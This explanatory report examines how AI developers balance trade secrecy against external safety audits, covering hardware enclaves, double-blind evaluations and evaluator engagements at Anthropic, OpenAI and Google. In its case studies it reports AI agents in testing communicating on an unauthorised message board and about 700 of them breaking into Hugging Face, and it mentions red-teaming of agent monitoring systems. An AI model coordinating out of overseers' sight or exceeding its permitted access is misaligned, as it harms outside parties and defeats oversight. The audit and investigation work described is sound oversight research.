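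The board's public reports list many faults in Huawei's code but no leak of it. Because the staff examined only one company's products, they had little chance to carry know-how between competitors. A government body decided what to publish about their work, which made it harder for Huawei to suppress bad news. A small auditor without government backing might struggle to publish similar reports about a company that paid it.

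### An interface that returns only results

Auditors can sometimes get an answer without seeing the secret. The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this, called PySyft. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many documents about nerve agents a developer used in training. The developer supplies invented records in the same format as the real ones, and the auditor writes a program and tests it on them. The developer's staff check that the program returns only what the two sides agreed on, then run it on the real data and give the auditor only the count.

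OpenMined and the non-profit research group EleutherAI have demonstrated this kind of query on a non-public training dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes two other uses of OpenMined's software, in an evaluation project with the UK AI Safety Institute and in a study of social media recommendations with the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and companies against violent extremism online.

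A developer can also cap how much data leaves its machines. An auditor limited to a megabyte a day would need more than 2,700 years to copy a terabyte of weights. Apollo Research has suggested such limits for evaluators who need raw chains of thought in bulk, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. A cap does little to protect the training recipe, though, because its valuable part may fit in a sentence.

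A developer that checks each request separately can still reveal a secret, because an auditor can combine the answers. For example, an auditor could ask for the number of tokens from all licensed sources, and then for the number from all but one. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the number of tokens from the omitted source. To prevent this, the developer has to check all the requests together or add a small random error to each answer, which makes the audit less precise.

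This arrangement protects the developer better than the auditor, because the developer's staff learn what the auditor is testing and the auditor has to trust them to run the program on the real model or data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one where each party needs something from the other that the other wants to keep private. For instance, the evaluator may need to use the model's weights, while the model's owner needs the test questions in order to run them. Evaluators want to hide their questions because a model that has trained on them will score too well, and because some of them, such as questions about cyberattacks, contain dangerous information.

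### How an enclave works

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can come to trust one. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software it loads, and signs the list of hashes.

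Before sending any data, each user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprints won't match. This process, called attestation, could have helped with the problem at the Huawei centre, because it shows which program is running. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using it to let users verify that a model is the version that passed an audit.

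An enclave works well when both parties can read the whole program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers and prints only the richer one's name, confirm that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

In an audit, however, both the developer's code for running the model and the auditor's code for testing it may be secret. A fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The developer's code might save the auditor's questions to a file and send it out later, and the auditor's code might do the same with the weights. Neither party can rule this out without reading the code that the other wants to keep secret.

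Double-blind evaluation tries to solve this by letting each party black out parts of its code. A model's code is built from ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, that aren't secret in themselves. A checking program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party reads the rest of the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. The parties also agree beforehand on who will receive the results.

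They still have to limit those results, because an auditor's hidden code could disguise a few of the weights as test scores even if it only does arithmetic. If the enclave returns only 100 scores of four bytes each, the auditor can extract at most 400 bytes.

### The Gemini pilot

Google and AVERI tried the method in the summer of 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The weights and the questions were encrypted and sent separately to an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, and AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another evaluation with its own private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class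 AI model* counts the Gemini tests as the first to protect both sides' real secrets, because a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google says that the evaluator couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the questions. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. Running Gemini using only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

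An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against its users. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model AVERI was testing. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the name "double-blind" implies, but much less than if it had sent its questions through the ordinary interface.

The pilot was also an easy case for protecting trade secrets. AVERI saw only the model's answers, which customers can buy, so the enclave added more protection for AVERI's questions than for Google's weights. The model had been on general sale for over a year and fitted on one chip. Trask and colleagues haven't yet tried clusters of enclaves, which they say frontier models with trillions of weights will need.

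The reported slowdown was under 5 percent, but that figure came from Nvidia's 2023 measurements rather than from the pilot. Staff time was the greater burden. Legal agreements and code review were reportedly the main bottleneck, but the hours spent on each were not given.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

Deeper access slows an enclave down more. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the open model GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 chips while recording its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the test for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. They also give these timings, which show where the delay comes from:

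| How the model ran | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| In the slow mode that recording requires | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| In slow mode, with the recording tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave slowed normal running by 6.7 percent and recording of the model's activations by 33.4 percent. Normally, the main processor stores the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token as a sequence, which the AI chip replays on a single command. The recording tool turns this shortcut off because it has to copy activations between steps, so the processor sends the instructions one by one. Inside an enclave, each instruction has to cross an encrypted link.

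The recording tool slowed the model far more than the enclave did. Recording activations took 3.5 times as long as normal running without an enclave and 4.9 times as long with one. If an audit needed $10,000 of chip time for recording, the enclave would add about $3,300. That is very little compared with the value developers place on their weights, so slowness is a weak reason to refuse. Tinfoil sells enclaves, so it has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but its figures show a larger one than Google's pilot report does. The test used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it doesn't show whether a developer would trust an enclave with secret weights.

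Enclaves might also help regulators supervise a model over a longer period. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that compares each action of an AI agent with a list of permitted actions, blocks any that don't match, and keeps a signed record. Several regulators can check this record without seeing the weights or trusting one another. The system added less than 1 percent to the running time, but its designers also used open models.

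These methods do little to protect the training recipe, which an auditor can learn from documents and staff. *Auditor in a box* suggests putting an AI model inside an enclave and having it repeatedly check a developer's internal practices. The outside auditor would receive the model's conclusions without reading the records, which would keep a good deal of know-how from the auditor. But the auditor would depend on the model to notice what matters, and a developer might write its records to mislead the model.

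Enclaves also have security weaknesses. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence. The month that paper came out, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Because the attack requires physical access, a developer's weights are fairly safe if the developer houses the server and at greater risk if the auditor does. But housing it with the developer leaves the auditor's questions more exposed.

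### Rules for the people involved

Most of these methods control what leaves a room or a machine. They do much less to control what an auditor remembers, so developers worried about know-how reaching a competitor also need rules about the auditors themselves. The table shows how far each arrangement addresses the developers' three objections.

| Arrangement | Leaks | Know-how reaching rivals | Harmful publication |
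|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work on an offline machine | Largely | Hardly | No |
| Interface or enclave that returns only results | Largely | Partly, since the auditor sees less | Only if the results are harmless |
| Separate teams for each developer | Partly | Largely | No |
| Cooling-off period | No | Largely | No |
| Company observer | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Company review of the report | No | No | Largely |

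On-site work suits secrets that people need to read, such as research notes. Charnock and colleagues also recommend it to reduce the risk of white-box access. It can lower the quality of an audit, because auditors may have to work without their usual software or their colleagues' advice, as the expert in the Pickett case complained. The developer can avoid much of this by letting auditors install their own tools before the machine goes offline and by clearing a few more specialists to join them. The developer should also keep a backup of the auditors' work that its own engineers can't erase.

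An auditing organisation could use separate teams, assigning each evaluator to only one of several competing developers. A stricter version would also limit what each team member sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some information on-site to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Separating teams makes it harder to compare companies, because an evaluator who has seen how three developers monitor their AI agents is more likely to notice what a fourth has left out. Separation is also hard for small organisations. If 20 evaluators split into five teams of four, some teams may have nobody who can interpret a model's activations. The teams could still share test methods and general lessons, provided someone checked that these didn't reveal a developer's techniques.

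A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait after an audit before they audit or work for a competing developer. If an evaluator spends three months on each audit and then waits six, she can audit a competing developer only once every nine months instead of every three, though she may have other work in between. The wait can still be worthwhile because secrets lose their value quickly. Six months is longer than OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1, but shorter than the lead OpenAI had while developing o1 in secret.

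Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, mainly to keep auditors independent. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason to go easy on it. American law already bars accountants from certain senior finance jobs at a company for a year after they have audited it. Unlike most of these safeguards, a cooling-off period can make an audit more independent, but it may also put off good candidates who don't want to restrict their next job.

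A company observer reduces auditors' independence more than the other arrangements do. The observer might catch someone photographing a screen, but would also learn what the auditors suspected, and employees might speak less freely in interviews. Northern California's model order is a sensible compromise that lets a company watch the people who inspect its source code, but only to make sure they don't copy or transmit it. An AI developer could likewise have a security guard watch the room without reading the auditors' notes, and keep its managers out of interviews.

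Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. This protects secrets but leaves outsiders relying on those who can read the full report. The Gemini pilot kept even more confidential. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model.

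## What happened when AI companies let evaluators in

In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. It worked under confidentiality agreements and later said it hadn't had the access it needed for a proper evaluation. In the summer of 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside OpenAI with access to the company's internal code. Several such engagements took place that year, and their terms show how companies try to protect their trade secrets when they let evaluators in.

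### How to tell a sincere objection from a pretext

A company's motives are hard to observe, but its other choices offer clues. Five questions help to bring them out:

- Is the information still secret? A company can't protect what it has already published or what its customers can work out.
- Do suppliers, customers or business partners already get it? If so, the company has to explain why an evaluator under the same confidentiality terms would be more dangerous.
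- Did the company refuse a safer form of access? A company that only wants to protect a document should be willing to show it in a locked room.
- Does the company object to evaluators seeing the information, or to their publishing it? A trade secret survives a confidential inspection but not publication.
- Does the objection disappear when disclosure suits the company?

It matters what a company wants to remove, because an embarrassing finding isn't a trade secret. But companies are entitled to choose when they reveal information. A new model's size, for example, can be a real secret until the company advertises it at launch. It is more suspicious when a company publishes flattering figures and withholds unflattering ones of the same kind.

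A single refusal proves little, because refusals often have innocent explanations, so it's better to look at several of a company's choices. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of trade secret objections are pretexts, and that companies refuse a safer alternative in 60 percent of those cases but in only 20 percent of sincere ones. A refusal would then raise the chance of a pretext from 30 to 56 percent. A second, independent clue of equal strength would raise it to 79 percent.

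### Four competitors in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing.

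METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which appeared in May. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but they received a nearly final draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing.

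These terms fit a sincere concern about secrets fairly well, because each company controlled the facts it had supplied but not METR's conclusions. The four companies compete directly, yet all of them let METR see unreleased models, so they evidently thought it could keep their secrets from one another.

Another term let a company leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as the company hadn't yet approved the release of any non-public information. Trade secrecy doesn't explain this term, because a company worried about a particular fact could redact it. The main use of a silent exit is to escape a bad result. METR offered it to get companies to join a pilot, and without it there might have been no report. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

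METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and challenged redactions only when they seemed quite important. METR says it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected such decisions. No company had to invoke a trade secret to get METR to hold back in these ways, so a rule against unjustified redactions wouldn't change this restraint.

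The report opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing important to METR's conclusions was missing. This is more reassuring than a company's own word, since METR had seen the missing material. But METR decided what counted as important, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

### What Anthropic showed METR

In another exercise, proposed by a member of Anthropic's staff, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received a redacted version. Restricting the report this way strongly protects against know-how spreading through an evaluation group, but it also leaves fewer people able to check the work. METR published more of the findings in May as part of its report on the four companies.

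Anthropic has also let METR read material removed from Anthropic's publications. For one review, Anthropic shared a version of a risk report with five passages that the public version omits, shared a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. METR used this evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and tried to indicate where non-public information influenced its conclusions.

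METR published its original review of that section alongside the updated one. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes anticipated in the updated review to its public report, and promised another review if the revision differed in important ways. Anthropic had thus shown METR its intended changes before making them public. It could do this safely because METR was bound to confidentiality, and it made the review more useful because Anthropic was about to replace the existing report.

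Redactions can still mislead the public. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. Examples missing from the public version had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know this only because METR could describe how the missing examples affected its assessment, which is much more useful than a note that something is missing. Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep the examples private, since a detailed account of weak monitoring could help someone exploit it.

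### Inside OpenAI's code

OpenAI allowed a similar visit from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the visit, by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety research group. The two visitors could use OpenAI's internal codebase, read its documents and its monitoring system's settings, and interview about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR published an account of the exercise on 22 October.

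Source code came first on the list of secrets that xAI accused OpenAI of taking. How much of its own recipe OpenAI exposed depends on which parts of the code the visitors could open, but they clearly had more access than a customer or a typical supplier would. Having allowed this, OpenAI could hardly argue that no outsider can safely have such access, though it could still argue that two people doing a narrow task and writing for its own staff were a smaller risk than a permanent team with a right to publish.

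### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

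The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. METR had already published similar versions of six of them. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was worth asking, though the answer could shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

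METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the outside researchers couldn't question the main model, and the agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If so, the restriction on the model was a security measure and was not imposed because the researchers were outsiders.

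OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 of the agents' transcripts, which included raw chains of thought, and then about 200 more at their request. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the researchers found that this selection contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30 percent.

The researchers had asked for much broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take substantially more time, and the researchers agreed to proceed if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI later collected a larger set anyway and invited them back. On 15 August it gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search much like one they had proposed. The final collection covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially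 expanded their account as a result.

In early August, the researchers had a small sample that OpenAI had chosen, and the company said that a better one would take too long. Its later conduct suggests that time was the main problem, although an outsider could easily have suspected it of hiding evidence at the time. If the researchers had left after two days, as they originally planned, they would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

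OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It cited intellectual property for these changes:

| What OpenAI removed or limited | What a competitor might have learned | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Some background on how it trained and used the main model | Part of the recipe for an unreleased model | A possible explanation of the behaviour |
| Figures about the length of transcripts and the scale of the experiments | How much computing OpenAI spends on such tests | The exact scale |
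| Part of the name an agent had given itself | Probably the size of the agent's budget | Almost nothing |
| All but 30 excerpts of raw chain of thought | Very little from so few excerpts | The exact wording of some of the reasoning |
| How the researchers estimated the length of gaps in the records | Something about how OpenAI runs its agents | A way to check one of the estimates |

The background on the model's training is the easiest of these to defend. It was still secret, it concerned a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and a well-equipped competitor might have been able to use it. The lost estimate matters less because the researchers used a second method to check whether the records were complete and got a consistent result.

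The limit on raw chain of thought is harder to justify. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 excerpts, which would total about 10,000 tokens if each had 100. That is too little text to copy a model from. DeepSeek used some 800,000 complete examples to distil R1 into a small model. OpenAI may have feared that the wording would reveal something about how it trains models to reason, or it may have been applying a general rule. The limit did little damage, because the researchers could paraphrase the excerpts they couldn't quote. However, they marked places where they weren't sure what the original meant, and readers can't help resolve those without seeing the text.

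OpenAI sent comments on four versions of the report between 2 and 24 August. The researchers made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company doesn't need to comment on tone to protect its secrets, though one that knows a complicated incident well may have good reasons to object to how a report describes it. The researchers stood by their conclusions. They also wrote that they knew throughout that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions.

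OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the researchers' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its report, but the researchers didn't see that report before it came out and had no mandate to check its claims.

Some readers thought the terms were far too narrow. One commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted it to give investigators the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a crash. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the investigation's limits terrifying in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. They reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, beginning in late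 May. But the period agreed for the investigation started on 26 June, and the researchers couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI had already said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, so the limits on scope didn't keep that secret, but they did prevent outsiders from judging how the company had responded. There were practical reasons for a narrow scope, because OpenAI's own inquiry was unfinished and three people can't investigate everything in six days. However, trade secrecy was not a good reason to prevent outsiders from judging the company's response.

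OpenAI didn't generally distrust METR with secrets either. The investigation overlapped with the three-week visit in which another METR employee had access to OpenAI's codebase. But the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems for evidence and had to ask staff for data. Their access may have differed so much because the visitors were writing mainly for OpenAI and the investigators for the public, though it was also probably easier to plan a visit than to open the systems involved in a live security incident.

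### The argument over publication

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, although OpenAI's document of 22 September also noted the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property. In private talks, however, both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), which adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

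OpenAI told Reuters it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers when it has made substantial cuts. This is close to what happened after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work.

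Anthropic's distinction is partly reasonable. An inexperienced evaluator may misunderstand a result, or not realise that a harmless-looking number would interest a competitor. But Anthropic could deal with both problems by correcting errors and redacting secrets. A right to approve the whole report also allows it to block a conclusion that contains no secret. Among these engagements, this is the clearest case of a company asking for more control than its stated fear requires. The right would be less troubling if it expired after a fixed period, or if Anthropic had to give its reasons to someone independent.

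The wording of the contracts is unclear because the two second-hand accounts contradict each other. Stan writes that a contract Reuters saw lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital writes that some contracts forbid this. A ban would be much more usual in a confidentiality agreement, but it would leave open the more important question of who decides what is confidential.

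On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI had a comparable plan to let outside groups test models during training. Evaluators could then see unreleased work earlier, when a leak would do the most damage, which suggests that OpenAI also thinks it can manage the risk.

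### Evaluators with other ties

In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, will do the work. Accenture has a much closer commercial relationship with Anthropic than METR does. It is the largest user of Claude Code, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't yet exist.

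Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its evaluators may still hesitate to offend an important partner. If Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports covers Accenture, Anthropic will both pay for the evaluation and decide whether anyone can read it. There are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so readers will have to judge each arrangement by its terms.

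Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2025, so Anthropic's decision to start with Accenture also suggests it didn't believe that an evaluator with ties to a competitor would inevitably pass on know-how. Large consulting firms are used to keeping clients' teams apart, and they can pay damages if they fail, which a small non-profit can't. This difference would justify asking METR for stricter precautions or insurance, but not refusing it similar access. Anthropic gave METR that access within a month.

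In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement on further tests. A developer that gives its main competitor this kind of access can't plausibly deny it to a neutral evaluator on grounds of secrecy. This argument doesn't extend to reading code or watching training, which neither company offered the other in 2025.

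Some refusals aren't evidence about whether audits threaten trade secrets. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On the day Semafor published the story, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. It wouldn't have made that promise if it were simply afraid of outsiders. It may have had concerns about sharing the model with a foreign government, or too little time before release, but Semafor's account doesn't establish which. It would be unfair to call the refusal a pretext without knowing what reason Anthropic gave.

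### Staff time, security and overlapping information

Even routine testing takes work from the AI company. Anthropic said its early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support. This was reportedly partly because Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while trying to keep a model running for the evaluators, and both organisations kept changing their points of contact. At OpenAI, nine researchers spoke to the Hugging Face investigators in some depth while the company was still dealing with the incident, and others had to find and assemble the data.

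Interviews alone needn't be a great burden. If a dozen employees each gave an evaluator three hours, the total would be 36 hours, or about one person's work week. Preparing data and secure access takes much longer, but companies can reuse some of that work for the next evaluation. The Accenture project also suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. If Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly, it will pay $200 million a year, about 1 percent of what it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

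A company short of staff should therefore be able to offer a later date or a smaller project. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it let the investigators proceed with incomplete data and then invited them back for more. A company that refuses every date, and won't let anyone pay for the extra work, probably has another reason for refusing. But a company that cites trade secrets when it is only short of staff isn't necessarily hiding anything.

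Security explains some omissions better than competition does. The Hugging Face investigators left out the names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. A competitor would gain nothing from those names, but publishing them could draw attackers to the services or harm innocent businesses. Security is also a reason to withhold weaknesses in a company's monitoring, but that reason should fade once the company has fixed them, so it is fair to ask for a date after which evaluators can publish more. The ten weeks between the visit to OpenAI and the public account gave the company some time to make changes.

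Cases are hardest when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Someone familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A company protecting a real secret and one using secrecy as an excuse may request the same redaction, so it can be impossible to tell them apart from the redaction alone.

In one example from the Hugging Face report, an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training could explain why so many of them followed requests from strangers on a message board. Its details would be valuable to a competitor that wants its own agents to work in large teams. Wijk and colleagues were able to publish the general point, but the terms of the investigation didn't let them look into it.

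OpenAI could have shown the evaluators the training method in confidence, removed the details from the report and let them say whether the method had contributed to the attack. This would have protected the secret from competitors as well as leaving the question out. It would have taken more time, and OpenAI's own researchers may not have known the answer by August. OpenAI will no longer have that excuse for refusing such an inspection once its inquiry is complete.
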